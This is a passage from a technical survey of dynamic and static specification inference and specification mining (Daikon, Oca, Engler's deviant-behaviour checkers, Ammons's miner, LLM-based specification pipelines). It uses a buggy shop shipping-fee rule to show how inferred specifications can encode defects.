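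Many current tools work the same way but have a language model propose the candidates. *Beyond Basic Specifications?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares tools that delete candidates that fail the proof with tools that have the model rewrite them, and finds that deletion is more efficient while rewriting is better at correcting specifications. Both kinds of tool test whether the specification agrees with the code.

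For the shop, a proof would cover Beh(I), the set of everything the code can do. It would remove the spurious rule "the total is 1 to 200", because the code also accepts an order of 300. It would keep "the fee is 0 or 5" and "if the fee is 5, the total is at most 50", because both are true throughout Beh(I). The last rule encodes a defect, but the checker can't detect this because the rule conflicts only with Beh(R), what the shop requires, which the checker never receives.

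Using a static checker to remove rules it can't prove can also remove a correct requirement, as can the pipeline that validates specifications against the code. Suppose orders of 50 or more should ship free, but a bug makes the code charge shipping on orders of exactly 50. If the tests never include an order of 50, the correct rule fits every run, but the static checker will delete it because the code violates it.

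Checkers also reject some rules that are true of the code because they can't find a proof. Ernst and colleagues add that recorded runs show facts about how other software uses a function, which static analysis can't discover, so they regard the two approaches as complementary.

### Candidates without templates

A detector that uses templates can find only the rules its templates can express. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) describes Oca, a tool that replaces the templates with a language model. For each function's entry and exit, Oca gives the model the function's code and information about the surrounding class, and asks for up to five conditions. It discards those that are malformed or trivially true, inserts the rest into the program as checks and runs the existing tests. Oca reports a condition if the tests reach it at least once and never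 make it false. It omits Daikon's chance test because it has so few candidates.

An arbitrary condition run inside a program may change the program's data, trigger other checks or never finish. If a test starts to fail, Oca searches for the responsible conditions and disables them. It also prevents one check from triggering another and stops runs that appear to hang.

Oca's rules are often more informative than Daikon's. One function in Spring, a widely used Java framework, converts a collection to another type. Oca found that the function returns the value unchanged if it already has a suitable type. Daikon reported only that the function does not change one internal field. Across 11 projects, an average of 28% of Oca's invariants called project-specific functions, which Daikon's templates cannot do. Oca took 566 minutes, 27 GB of disk space and about $55 in model fees, while Daikon took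 2,817 minutes and 827 GB. In a blind review of 50 invariants from each tool, the reviewers classified 18% of Oca's and 76% of Daikon's as coincidences of the particular runs observed.

These figures provide little information about encoded defects. The reviewers counted an invariant as a false positive only if it had survived because the tests lacked a counterexample. "An order of 50 pays 5" has no counterexample in the faulty code, so it would not count as a false positive.

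Arvan and colleagues used two invariant detectors, Oca and Daikon, to infer invariants from faulty programs containing 25 real bugs, leaving out the tests that revealed each bug. They then ran those tests and counted a bug as exposed if the tests broke an inferred invariant that also held in the fixed program. Oca exposed nine bugs and Daikon four. Five of the 25 bugs came from a single project, where Oca exposed all five and Daikon one. On the other 20, Oca exposed four and Daikon three.

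One of the bugs was in a function that adds up squared errors. In exact arithmetic the sum can never be negative, and from the ordinary tests both tools inferred that it is at least zero. On one unusual input, rounding produced about −0.000000000000007, which broke the rule and exposed the bug. If that input had been among the original tests, both tools would have discarded the rule. The experiment therefore shows that invariants can expose a bug when the runs used for inference don't trigger it, but it doesn't test what happens when they do, as with the order of 50.

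A language model could in principle help with that case too, because it can read names and comments as well as code. If a comment in the checkout function mentioned free shipping from 50, the model might propose the correct rule. But Oca would then run the tests and delete the rule if they included a single order of 50. Arvan and colleagues also chose the prompt whose conditions most often survived the tests, which favours agreement with the code. A prompt that led the model to describe what a faulty function should do would score lower whenever the tests reached the fault.

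## How many inferred invariants are accidents of the runs observed?

Estimates of the share of Daikon's invariants that don't hold for every possible run of the program range from under 5% to 76%. Much of the difference comes from the tests that supplied the runs, and some from which invariants the researchers counted.

### From a few accidents to a majority

The lowest figure is from *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications* (Nimmer and Ernst, 2002). Nimmer and Ernst ran Daikon on 11 Java programs of up to 1,031 lines, excluding comments and blank lines. They added the inferred invariants to the source code and used ESC/Java, a static checker, to try to prove that the programs could never fail with certain errors, such as reading past the end of an array. ESC/Java proved 530 of Daikon's 554 invariants (96%). Nimmer and Ernst had to supply 55 more to complete the proofs, so Daikon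 had found 91% of the final set. Most of the 24 unproved invariants were also true, but ESC/Java failed to prove some of them because its language could not refer to the elements of a Java collection.

These results come from tests that Nimmer and Ernst had improved. Two of the programs had no tests, and some others had tests that called each function only three or four times. The unproved invariants showed where the tests were weak. In the tests for dividing polynomials, for example, every negative coefficient had a numerator of −1. Daikon reported this as a rule, ESC/Java couldn't prove it, and the researchers could then add other negative coefficients. For all but one program, the improvements took less than half an hour. The 96% was therefore measured after someone had used a static checker to find and remove accidents. A programmer who ran Daikon on the original tests would have got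 more accidental invariants.

Tests of a whole system gave good invariants immediately, but unit tests, which try one part of a program on chosen values, gave poor ones. Unit tests concentrate on boundary cases and make few calls, which interferes with Daikon's check for coincidence. This is a problem for the shop, because unit tests are the most likely to include an order of exactly 50.

The highest figure is from Arvan and colleagues, whose blind reviewers classified 38 of 50 Daikon invariants as coincidences. The invariants came from six large open-source projects, run with their existing tests. Daikon or its tracer could not handle full traces for three of the projects, so Daikon used a sample of the executions, and a false rule can survive in a sample that omits the run that breaks it. Nimmer and Ernst had also excluded redundant invariants and any that ESC/Java's language could not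 express, while Arvan and colleagues sampled from a much larger output, with 312,607 invariants for one project. Their sample of 50 leaves a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, which is small compared with the gap between the two studies.

Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (2009), in *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts*, ran Daikon on 25 classes (units of code that combine data with the functions that use it), some from widely used libraries and some written by students. About a third of the more than 19,500 inferred conditions were incorrect or irrelevant. Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding User Understanding*, reported that an average of 10% were incorrect when the test suites were large, though the share for individual programs ranged from 0% to 60%. The two figures are compatible, because the first includes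 irrelevant conditions, which can be true, and because smaller test suites leave more accidental conditions.

### Can people pick out the accidents?

If a tool reports some false invariants, a programmer could read the list and delete them. Staats and colleagues tested this with 30 students in South Korea, some with several years of industry experience. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of three Java classes (a stack, a matrix and a polynomial) and ran Daikon on the results. Each participant studied one class and wrote five invariants for it, then marked between 84 and 127 of Daikon's invariants as correct or incorrect.

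To decide which answers were right, the researchers looked for a counterexample to every invariant. They ran 100,000 random tests, then ran a second random tester, written specifically for the class under test, for 24 hours, and examined the remaining invariants by hand. Between 17% and 35% of the invariants were false. Participants misjudged on average 9.1% to 31.7% of the true invariants and 26.1% to 58.6% of the false ones, depending on the class under test and the group of students.

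Of the stack class's 85 invariants, 55 were true and 30 false. In the weaker of the two groups, the average participant recognised 74.5% of the true ones and 41.4% of the false ones. At those rates, someone who judged the whole list would keep about 41 true invariants and 18 false ones, which would lower the false share only from 35% to 30% and lose 14 true invariants. The group that was best at spotting false invariants worked on the matrix class. At that group's rates, someone who judged the whole matrix list would reduce the false share from 18% to 7%, but would discard about a quarter of the true invariants.

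Staats and colleagues could not explain why people made these mistakes. The participants' grades and experience did not predict them well, and neither did the complexity of the program or the invariant. No single type of invariant was hard for everyone, so a tool could not solve the problem by leaving one type out.

An earlier study by Nimmer and Ernst suggested that removing bad invariants was fairly easy. Its participants used ESC/Java, which flagged the invariants it could not prove, whereas Staats and colleagues' participants had only a printout of the code. The difference suggests that people need a tool to test invariants for them, at least when the code is unfamiliar.

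The participants also had an easier task than deciding what a program should do. Staats and colleagues told them the invariants were for regression testing, which checks that later versions still behave like the current one, so participants could assume the code was right. The researchers also removed all invariants about a function's inputs, because a tester can't know which inputs the programmer meant to allow. A participant who read the shop's checkout code carefully would have marked "an order of 50 pays 5" as correct, and the researchers would have scored that answer as right.

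### Searching for runs that break a rule

Extra testing removes overfit invariants because one exception is enough to disprove each of them. The arithmetic is the same as for Daikon's chance test. A rule that fails on one input in 1,000 has a 0.999^1,000 chance, or about 37%, of surviving 1,000 independent random tests, but practically no chance of surviving 100,000. A rule that fails on one input in 100,000 will almost certainly survive 1,000 tests and has a 37% chance of surviving 100,000. Running a hundred times as many tests can therefore catch rules whose exceptions are a hundred times rarer, but rules with even rarer exceptions will still tend to survive.

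Very small test suites produce obviously accidental invariants. *Inferring Loop Invariants by Mutation, Dynamic Analysis, and Static Checking* (2014) describes a tool that ran Daikon on binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list. From the initial tests, Daikon inferred 62 candidate loop invariants, most of them false. One arose because the tests put only two values, 0 and −915, into the lists.

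A programmer can also get more out of existing tests. The survey *Loop invariants* (2012) reports a proposal to build two test suites in different ways and keep only the rules that both produce. It also says that, with the latest improvements at the time, over 99% of the rules a tool infers from runs can be true of the code. *Are My Invariants Valid?* (2019) draws a random tenth of a project's tests 100 times and infers rules from each sample. A rule that fits one sample but fails on another is known to be false, although it looked plausible. The paper uses these rules to train a model that recognises similar false rules that the full test suite never breaks.

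Recent tools generate the extra runs themselves. *ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) prompts a language model for candidate invariants and several sets of test inputs. It then chooses the set that executes the most lines of code and deletes every candidate that fails on those tests. On a benchmark of standard data structures, with only 5 to 15 short tests for each, this raised the pass rate of the remaining invariants to 100%. The tests contain no expected outputs because they are meant to eliminate invariants, not to find faults in the program.

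*Code-Augur* (2026) describes a tool that looks for security holes and uses a more directed search to test inferred invariants. It gives each invariant to a fuzzer, a program that tries many random inputs and concentrates on variations of those that produced something interesting. The fuzzer looks for an input that breaks the invariant, which is easier than finding one that crashes the program. It keeps its interesting inputs, so each search builds on the ones before it.

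Fuzzing can also make the problem worse if it generates the rules. The tool in *Fuzzing Class Specifications* (2022) creates candidate rules at random, so that nobody has to write templates, and discards those that fail the tests. So many survive that the tool has to group similar ones and rank them. It ranks them using mutants, which are copies of the program with small deliberate changes.

When a search finds an input that breaks a rule, someone has to decide whether the rule was spurious or the program has a bug. Nimmer and Ernst had such a case in Java's own library. Daikon reported that when a program asked for the text form of a list, the list never contained an empty (null) element. The rule held only because the tests, which executed every line of the code, never tried such a list. The report led the researchers to try one, and the function failed with an error that a later version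 of Java corrected. If a tool had found the same input automatically and deleted the rule without reporting it, nobody would have learned of the bug. In the shop, such a tool would delete "orders of 50 or more ship free", as a static checker would, and keep "an order of 50 pays 5".

### What the studies counted as correct

An invariant can be true of the code, useful for some task, or intended by the people responsible for the program. Nimmer and Ernst measured the first two. They observed that a program has no single correct specification, so they chose a task, proving the absence of certain errors, and compared Daikon's output with a set of invariants sufficient for that task. Several sets would have worked, and they chose the one that required the fewest changes to Daikon's output. They wrote that "No checker can assess how well the specifications reflect programmer intent."

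Nimmer and Ernst did consider intent, but not in their count. They expected Daikon to report that unused slots in the stack program are always empty, but it didn't, because the function that clears the stack left old items behind. They judged this to be an error and corrected their copy of the program. The stack program's perfect score in the results table, with 25 invariants proved and none missing, is therefore for the corrected version, not the original.

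Polikarpova and colleagues compared the conditions Daikon inferred with an independent standard, those that programmers had already written in the same classes. Daikon produced about five times as many relevant conditions as the programmers, but found only around 60% of the programmers' conditions. If the shop's programmer had written "orders of 50 or more ship free" into the checkout code, Daikon would not have inferred it from a run at 50, and this comparison would have counted it as missing. But Daikon can also miss a condition because it has no template for it, and Polikarpova and colleagues describe programmers' conditions as usually incomplete and occasionally wrong, so the missing 40% does not estimate how often code departs from intent.

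### A faulty rule that passes both checks

*Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?*, by Tianhai Liu and colleagues, defines success as agreement with the code. Its pipeline hides the code from the language model, then validates the model's specification against that code. The model receives only the function's name and inputs, the tests, and a record of selected values before and after each call.

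The specification has to pass two checks. The consistency check searches for a run of the code that satisfies the specification's conditions on inputs but breaks its conditions on results. This search follows each loop for only a limited number of steps, which was 5 in the experiment. The second check confirms that the specification allows every recorded run, including any that exceed that limit. If the specification fails, the pipeline reports the failure to the model, which can revise its answer up to three times.

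Liu and colleagues tried this on 22 small tasks and succeeded on 11, seven at the first attempt. Nine of the 11 failures occurred because the specification used features that the checking tool did not support, and the researchers' inspection suggested that most of these specifications were not wrong. In the other two, the tool rejected the specifications without giving a useful counterexample. The 50% success rate therefore mainly reflects the limits of the checker. It does not measure how often the model describes the code correctly, let alone how often it identifies what the programmer wanted.

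Suppose that the pipeline receives the shop's checkout code and the three recorded orders, with totals of 20, 50 and 80 and fees of 5, 5 and 0. Four possible specifications would fare as follows:

| Specification | Consistent with the code | Allows the recorded orders | Agrees with the shop's policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fee is 5 up to 50 and 0 above | yes | yes | no |
| The fee is 5 below 50 and 0 from 50 | no | no | yes |
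| The fee is 0 or 5 | yes | yes | yes, but it doesn't say which |
| The total must be below 100; the fee is 5 up to 50 and 0 above | yes | yes | no |

The first specification contains the same bug as the code. The code has no loops, so the consistency check can cover every possible total, but it finds no exception because the two agree. The second specification is the shop's actual policy. The checker would find that the code's result for an order of 50 violates it and would send this order back to the model as a counterexample, so the model would revise a correct specification to fit the bug.

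The fourth specification is both faulty and overfit, but it still passes. The consistency check covers only inputs that the specification allows, so it never includes an order of 120, and all the recorded orders are below 100. Liu and colleagues' prompt instructs the model not to turn unsupported assumptions into requirements, but neither check would detect the mistake if the model made it.

Tests are one way the shop's policy could reach the model. If someone had written a test that expected an order of 50 to ship free, that expectation would be in the model's input. But the code would still charge 5, so the consistency check would reject any specification that required free shipping for that order. At most, the test could lead the model to produce a vague specification, such as "the fee is 0 or 5".

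Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they trust the implementation as the reference, because they have in mind industrial systems that have been in use for years and already have regression tests. They also say that a specification that passes both checks is not necessarily complete. Their example shows how the method helps with such systems. A bank account function updates both a balance and a checksum, but the test checks only the balance. If someone later deleted the line that updates the checksum, the test would still pass, but the inferred specification would reveal the change. In the shop, a specification like this would catch accidental changes to the other fees, but it would also flag a fix to the bug.

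### Scoring specifications against their own code

Several other current evaluations of specifications written by language models also use the code as the standard. Chen and colleagues count a success when a verifier accepts the program together with its specification. *SPECMIND* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar standard based on tests. Its system writes postconditions, which are conditions on a function's result, and improves them over several attempts. A postcondition counts as correct if it holds on every test that the original function passes, and its completeness is the share of mutants it rejects. On 164 Python problems, the system reached 99.4% correctness and 89.6% completeness.

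Each of those problems comes with a reference solution and about 775 tests. If the solution is right, agreeing with it is nearly the same as agreeing with the task, so these scores are reasonable for that benchmark. They would be misleading for code that may have bugs. A common way to create a mutant is to replace one comparison with another, and replacing "above 50" with "50 or more" in the shop's code fixes the bug. The completeness score would count the corrected program as a defective copy and credit "An order of 50 pays 5" for rejecting it, while a specification that followed the shop's policy would fail the correctness test.

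Le and colleagues also report that, in a more direct test, their postconditions detected 1.42 to 2.14 times as many bugs as those of an earlier tool. Arvan and colleagues also tested for more than agreement with faulty code. In their experiment with 25 real bugs, they counted an invariant only if it also held in the version that programmers had fixed.

Sun and colleagues score invariants with hidden tests and mutants, but they also applied their tool to parts of Z3, a widely used program for solving logical problems, and asked its developers about the results. The developers confirmed most of the new invariants. Their confirmation is better evidence of intent than the automatic scores, because a developer can reject an invariant that is true of the code but not intended.

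*Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) infers how command-line programs behave by running them many times, and compares the results with specifications that people had written by hand for earlier projects. For *rm*, which deletes files, it prepared 8,749,056 combinations of options and files. Its specifications were correct for 59 of 60 commands and included some conditions that the handwritten ones had missed. The handwritten specifications provide an independent check, but only of behaviour, because they describe what the commands do so that other tools can speed up scripts or find errors in them. A tool that rearranges a script must account for the files *rm* will actually delete, even if *rm* has a bug.

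## Is the usual way of using an interface the correct way?

Many programmers call the same functions, and each has to work out how to use them properly. If nearly all of them release a lock after acquiring it, that is better evidence that releasing it is required than any number of runs of one program, because different programmers' mistakes are at least partly independent. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) used this idea to find bugs in the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD. Hundreds or thousands of developers had written Linux, and almost nobody had documented its internal rules.

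Engler and colleagues compare the task to catching a liar. If two witnesses contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if we don't know the truth. If thousands of people do something one way and one person does it differently, that person is probably wrong. Their tools apply both ideas to source code instead of traces, so the tools can check drivers for devices the researchers don't own.

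### Two beliefs that cannot both be true

A line of code often shows what its programmer assumed. For example, someone who divides by a number and wants the program to work must think the number is not zero. Engler and colleagues call such an assumption a belief, and their simplest checkers look for conflicting beliefs about pointers. A pointer holds the memory address of some data, or the special value "null" if there is no data. Trying to read data through a null pointer can crash the operating system.

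One function in a Linux driver receives a pointer called *tty*. The checker works through it like this:

1. At the start of the function, the checker has no information about *tty*.
2. The function reads data through *tty*. The programmer must have assumed that it was not null, so the checker records "not null".
3. Three lines later, the function tests whether *tty* is null and gives up if it is. This test is only worth writing if *tty* might be null, which conflicts with the record.

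If *tty* can be null, the function will fail before it reaches the null test, and the programmer should have put the test first. If *tty* can never be null, the test is useless and someone should delete it. The checker can't determine which case applies, but the function needs to change either way. A person who knows how the rest of Linux calls this function can tell which it is.

On Linux 2.4.7, the pointer checkers found 205 bugs and raised 40 false alarms. The same approach found 35 security holes in versions of Linux and OpenBSD. An address supplied by an ordinary program may be malicious, so an operating system must use special functions to copy the data safely instead of reading from the address directly. If code passes a pointer to one of these functions and also reads through it directly, the programmer has treated the pointer as both dangerous and safe. The checker can also compare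 different functions that do the same job. In Linux 2.4.1, 55 functions for writing to devices treated a certain input as dangerous, while two read through it directly, which was a bug in both cases.

A contradiction is convincing only if we can assume that programmers don't write pointless code. A careful programmer might test a pointer again a hundred lines later to be safe. Engler and colleagues therefore ignored repeated tests more than about ten lines apart, a limit they describe as arbitrary.

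This method could expose the shop's bug if the policy appeared in two places. Suppose the basket page offers free shipping on orders of 50 or more. A tool that treated this page and the checkout code as applying the same policy would report a conflict, but not which one to correct. If a programmer had made the same mistake in both places, the tool would find no conflict.

### Rare departures from a common pattern

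Most patterns in code are weaker evidence of what the programmer assumed. If one function is called after another, the programmer may think that the two belong together, or the order may be a coincidence. Engler and colleagues count occurrences to judge which is more likely.

They illustrate the method with a made-up program that has a lock and two variables, *a* and *b*. A lock lets only one part of a program use some shared data at a time. The code uses *a* four times, three of them while holding the lock, and *b* three times, only one of them while holding it. Using a variable while holding a lock it doesn't need is harmless, so the single protected use of *b* may be a coincidence. The checker starts by assuming that both variables need the lock, then counts how often the code obeys each rule.

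Let *n* be the number of places where a rule could apply and *e* the number where the code follows it. The checker ranks the exceptions to each rule by

z = (*e*/*n* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

Engler and colleagues usually set *p*₀ to 0.9. The top of the fraction is then the difference between the observed share and 90%. The bottom is the standard error, which is the typical random variation in that share if the code at each place independently followed the rule with probability 90%. For a rule that holds in 999 places out of 1,000,

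z = (0.999 − 0.9) / √(0.09/1,000) ≈ 0.099/0.0095 ≈ 10.4.

For the lock and *a*, with three places out of four, z = (0.75 − 0.9) / √(0.09/4) = −0.15/0.15 = −1. Some other counts show how the score behaves:

| Places that follow the rule | Share | z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 999 of 1,000 | 99.9% | 10.4 |
| 99 of 100 | 99% | 3.0 |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 |
| 3 of 4 (the lock and *a*) | 75% | −1.0 |
| 1 of 3 (the lock and *b*) | 33% | −3.3 |

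The score rises with the share of places that follow the rule and, for shares above 90%, with the number of places. The one exception among 1,000 goes to the top of the list, and the unprotected use of *a* comes before the unprotected uses of *b*. A rule that the code always follows may be a real requirement, but it has no exceptions that could be bugs.

The score measures how common a pattern is, not whether it is required. Suppose 950 places out of 1,000 follow a pattern that is only a habit, and 850 out of 1,000 follow a real requirement that programmers often forget. The habit gets a score of 5.3 and the requirement gets −5.3. With ten times as much code in the same proportions, the scores would be 16.7 and −16.7, so more data would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

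At first, Engler and colleagues chose a minimum score and treated every rule above it as real. If they set the minimum too low, they got far too many false alarms, and if they set it too high, they found nothing interesting. They did better by ranking the individual errors and reading down the list until there were too many false alarms to continue. They also gave extra weight to functions with names such as "lock", "unlock" and "release". Programmers choose such names to communicate with each other, so the names are evidence of intent that the counts don't contain.

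On Linux 2.4.1, the search for calls that belong in pairs found 23 errors and raised 11 false alarms. Another checker looked for functions whose results most callers test before use, and reported the callers that didn't test them. It found 154 errors and raised 16 false alarms on the same version.

The researchers found one of the worst bugs because the checker flagged correct code that was inconsistent with the buggy code. When the Linux function *seg_alloc* fails, it returns an error number encoded as a pointer, which callers must detect with a special test. The checker flagged a caller that used this test because it had not compared the result with null. This puzzled the researchers, since the checker reports a missing null comparison only if another caller makes one. They looked for that caller and found that it did test for null, so it would treat a failure as a success and then overwrite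 unrelated memory.

### Learning a whole protocol from runs

Engler and colleagues' checkers fill in templates such as "*b* must follow *a*". Ammons and colleagues' miner has no such templates and learns an automaton that can describe a whole protocol, including choices and loops. It learns from traces of program runs because source code also contains buggy paths and paths that no run can take, and nothing in the text distinguishes these from the correct ones.

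Take a server program that sets up a socket (an endpoint for network connections) and then handles two connections one after the other. The operating system numbers the socket 7 and the connections 8 and 10. The miner processes the trace in several steps:

1. An expert lists which inputs and results of each function change the state of a socket or depend on it. This has to happen once for each API. The user also chooses a starting call, in this case *accept*, which opens a connection.
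2. For each *accept* in the trace, the miner collects nearby calls that are linked to it by shared values. This gives two scenarios. Both include the calls that set up socket 7, but each has the reads, writes and close for only one connection.
3. The miner replaces 7 with one standard name and 8 or 10 with another. It also puts calls into a standard order where their order makes no difference, so that equivalent scenarios look identical.
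4. The learner arranges the scenarios as a tree and merges states that are about equally likely to lead to the same next few calls. Merging can create loops, so the automaton also allows sequences that nobody recorded, such as a longer series of reads.
5. The miner removes the rarely used arrows and discards the probabilities on the rest, leaving an ordinary automaton that a person can inspect.

In the last step, the miner calculates the probability that a scenario generated by the automaton will use each arrow, and removes arrows whose probability is below a chosen limit. Simple counts would not work here. If five scenarios each open a file, read it 2,000 times and close it, the "read" arrow has a count of 10,000 and the "open" arrow has a count of only 5, even though every scenario needs it. In the server program from earlier, this step would remove the path that never closes the socket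 if that path was rare enough in the traces.

### One documented rule and sixteen traces

Ammons and colleagues tested the miner on a documented rule of the X11 window system. A program claims ownership of "the selection" when its user selects something to copy, and the official manual says that the program must pass along the time of the event that triggered the claim, such as a mouse click. One of the researchers ran a number of widely used programs for a few minutes each, copying and pasting and trying other features.

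Trained on all the programs, the miner missed this rule because several traces violated it, so the researchers tried using the miner to help find those traces. They put the programs in random order, and an expert checked the automaton that the miner learned from the first trace. A tool then compared each new trace with the current automaton. A trace that passed joined the training data automatically. If a trace failed, the expert examined it and either rejected it or added it to the training data, which made the automaton more general. The 16 traces in this process had the following results:

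| Result | Traces |
| --- | --- |
| First trace, accepted by the expert | 1 |
| Passed automatically | 4 |
| Failed because the automaton was still too narrow, then accepted | 6 |
| Failed because of a harmless violation of the rule | 3 |
| Failed because of a bug | 2 |

The final automaton had six states and nine arrows, and it closely matched the manual's rule. It also included a common pattern in which programs repeat their claim until they confirm that it succeeded. The miner learned the rule only after someone who already knew it had removed the programs that broke it.

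Five of the 16 programs broke the rule, so the assumption that errors are rare was poor here. If each program counts as one vote, Engler and colleagues' formula gives the rule a score of −2.8, even though a clear majority of programs followed it.

The three harmless violations pose a different problem. They came from programs that used the selection mechanism to exchange their own messages rather than to copy and paste, so the rule did not apply. The manual did not mention this exception, and Ammons and colleagues concluded that the manual needed clarifying. But a trace from one of these programs looks like a violation, just as a trace from a buggy program does, so someone had to find out what each program was meant to do.

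The method did save the expert some work, because four traces passed automatically and didn't need inspecting. The saving might have grown with more programs, because failures became less common. After the first trace, five of the next six that the expert accepted had initially failed the check, compared with one of the four after that.

The experiment also compared frequency directly with the expert's judgement. The learned automaton originally had 27 states. The expert, who had not seen the miner's probabilities, removed 15 of them. The miner and the expert disagreed about five states. The expert kept one state with a likelihood of 5% and removed another with a likelihood of 20%, so no single likelihood cutoff could have reproduced the expert's choices.

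*Strauss* (Ammons, 2003), a dissertation named after the specification miner, derives 17 specifications for X11, whose libraries contain more than 2,000 functions, and uses them to find bugs in several widely distributed programs. It devotes a chapter to debugging the specifications themselves.

### How many of the mined rules are real?

The X11 experiment concerned one rule that the researchers already knew. To measure how well mining works when nobody has a particular rule in mind, someone has to judge every rule the miner produces. *Measuring Code Quality to Improve Specification Mining* (Le Goues and Weimer, 2012) reports how many real and false rules two miners found in the same million lines of Java. Both miners look for pairs of the form "after calling *a*, a program must eventually call *b*". A pair is real if every run that breaks it contains an error, and false otherwise.

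| Miner | Candidate rules | Real rules | Share real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engler and colleagues' ranking | 2,808 | 13 | 0.5% |
| Weimer and Necula's miner | 649 | 69 | 10.6% |

Many false pairs are common patterns that programs aren't required to follow. Java programs often call *hasNext*, which checks whether a list has another item, and then fetch the item, but a program can check without fetching. A database program often begins a transaction and then commits it, which makes the changes permanent, but it may cancel the transaction instead. Le Goues and Weimer developed a stricter miner that gives more weight to better-quality code, and the transaction rule was the only false one it still reported.

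Ranking pairs of calls by frequency does not separate these habits from requirements. In Ptolemy II, a program for designing models, code that calls *getReadAccess* must eventually call *doneReading*. Code that calls *isConstant* often also calls *isEvaluated*, but doesn't have to. The two pairs appear near each other in the ranked list of 655 candidates, along with "*print*, then *print*".

Weimer and Necula (2005), in *Mining Temporal Specifications for Error Detection*, improved on simple counting by considering where programmers make mistakes. Code for handling errors runs rarely, so programmers test it less and often get it wrong. For example, a function might open a file, read it and close it, but leave it open if the read fails. A pattern that programmers follow on ordinary paths but sometimes break on error paths looks like a requirement they forgot, because a habit would have no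 particular reason to fail there.

According to Le Goues and Weimer's earlier paper, *Specification Mining With Few False Positives* (2009), the miner keeps a pair of functions, *a* and *b*, only if *b* follows *a* on at least one error path and is missing after *a* on at least one other. Both functions must come from the same package, and every value that *b* uses must also appear in the call to *a*. These conditions raised the share of real rules among the miner's candidates about twentyfold, though almost nine in ten candidates were still false. The miner also found more than five times as many real rules, so the improvement did not come from more cautious selection.

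The 0.5% figure comes from a harsh test of Engler and colleagues' method, in which the ranking was run on Java programs instead of operating systems and without human guidance such as a list of important functions. Le Goues and Weimer's judgements about which rules were real seem fairly reliable. They consulted source code, comments and documentation, and found one mistake when they rechecked 120 randomly chosen judgements.

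### Why mostly false rules still lead to bugs

Engler and colleagues found hundreds of bugs even though only 13 of 2,808 candidate rules were real, partly because they didn't read the whole list. When they searched for paired calls, they examined the first reported error for the highest-ranked pair. If the pair turned out to be meaningless, they skipped its other reports and went on to the next pair. A false rule therefore took little of their time, even if it produced hundreds of false alarms. They stopped when too many of the pairs were false. Their 23 errors and 11 false alarms come from the part of the list they read, while the 0.5% rate of real rules covers every candidate with a positive score.

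Each real rule can also expose several bugs. In a slightly different count for seven Java programs, Le Goues and Weimer report that 50 methods broke the 13 real rules from Engler and colleagues' ranking, about four per rule, and that 426 methods broke 68 real rules from Weimer and Necula's miner, about six per rule. They did not confirm that each violation was a bug, and some may involve paths that the program can never take.

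A person reading a report that some code breaks a mined rule can judge that code without deciding whether the rule always holds. For example, the rule "a function that acquires a lock must release it" does not always hold in Linux, because some functions exist only to acquire a lock for their caller. But one sound driver acquired the system's main lock and, if a later check failed, returned without releasing it. Once the rule has directed them to this code, anyone who understands locks can see that it has a bug.

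Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how much time false alarms take and how serious the bugs are. At one minute per rule, judging all 2,808 candidates would take about 47 hours, and judging the other miner's 649 would take about 11. Either could be a good use of time if it prevents serious failures. Engler and colleagues had 19 false alarms in their search for security holes and said they would have accepted a much higher rate because the bugs were so serious.

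But false rules are much more harmful if nobody reviews them. If a company turned all 2,808 candidates into automatic tests, 2,795 would enforce something that nobody required. Code that cancelled a transaction for a good reason would fail one of them. So a list of mined rules can be very useful for finding possible bugs even though it would make a very poor specification.

Finding many bugs also doesn't show how many the method misses. *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors* (2017) tested four tools that look for incorrect uses of APIs. In a realistic setting, few of the tools' reports were correct, and the tools missed most of the known misuses. Researchers had usually not measured the misses. According to the evaluation, some of the false alarms came from the "naive assumption" that a departure from the most frequent usage is a misuse. It also found that a single project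 doesn't seem to contain enough examples for a tool to learn correct use.

More recent tools use language models to check rules on a much larger scale, but people still need to review the results. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) describes BugStone, which checked 135 rules at 148,664 places in Linux and flagged 22,568 possible violations. The paper calls the rate of false alarms "non-negligible" but manageable. Some false alarms occur because an unusual option changes how a function behaves and the rule no longer applies, much like the manual's rule and the three unusual X11 programs.

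*TyPatch* (2026) takes its rules from past fixes rather than from common usage. Three language models each received the same 100 fixes to Linux and wrote general rules from them. A tool then searched Linux 6.16 for code that broke these rules and found 559 bugs, of which kernel developers have confirmed 121. Rules from at least two of the models led to 377 of the bugs. A fix is evidence that a developer considered the old behaviour wrong, even if most other code still behaves that way.

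## What happens when most programs make the same mistake?

Suppose 1,000 programs connect to a server. Each should first check the server's certificate, a digital document that proves who runs the server, but 950 of them skip the check. Engler and colleagues score a rule by comparing the share of places that follow it with 90%, and on their scale the rule "connect without checking" scores about 5.3. A tool that relied on this score would report the 50 correct programs as errors.

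A tool that looks only for calls that programs must make would test the rule "check before connecting" instead. Only 5% of the programs follow that rule, so it scores about −90, and the tool would drop it and report none of the 950 faulty programs. A requirement gets a negative score whenever more than 10% of programs break it.

### How often apps get cryptography wrong

Cryptography is a good place to look for mistakes that most programs make, because experts can derive the rules from theory instead of from common usage. *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) checked apps against six rules. One forbids putting a fixed encryption key in an app, since anyone who downloads the app can extract it. Another forbids ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of a message identically and so reveals where the message repeats. Of 11,748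 apps that used cryptography, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one rule, and 7,656 (65%) used ECB.

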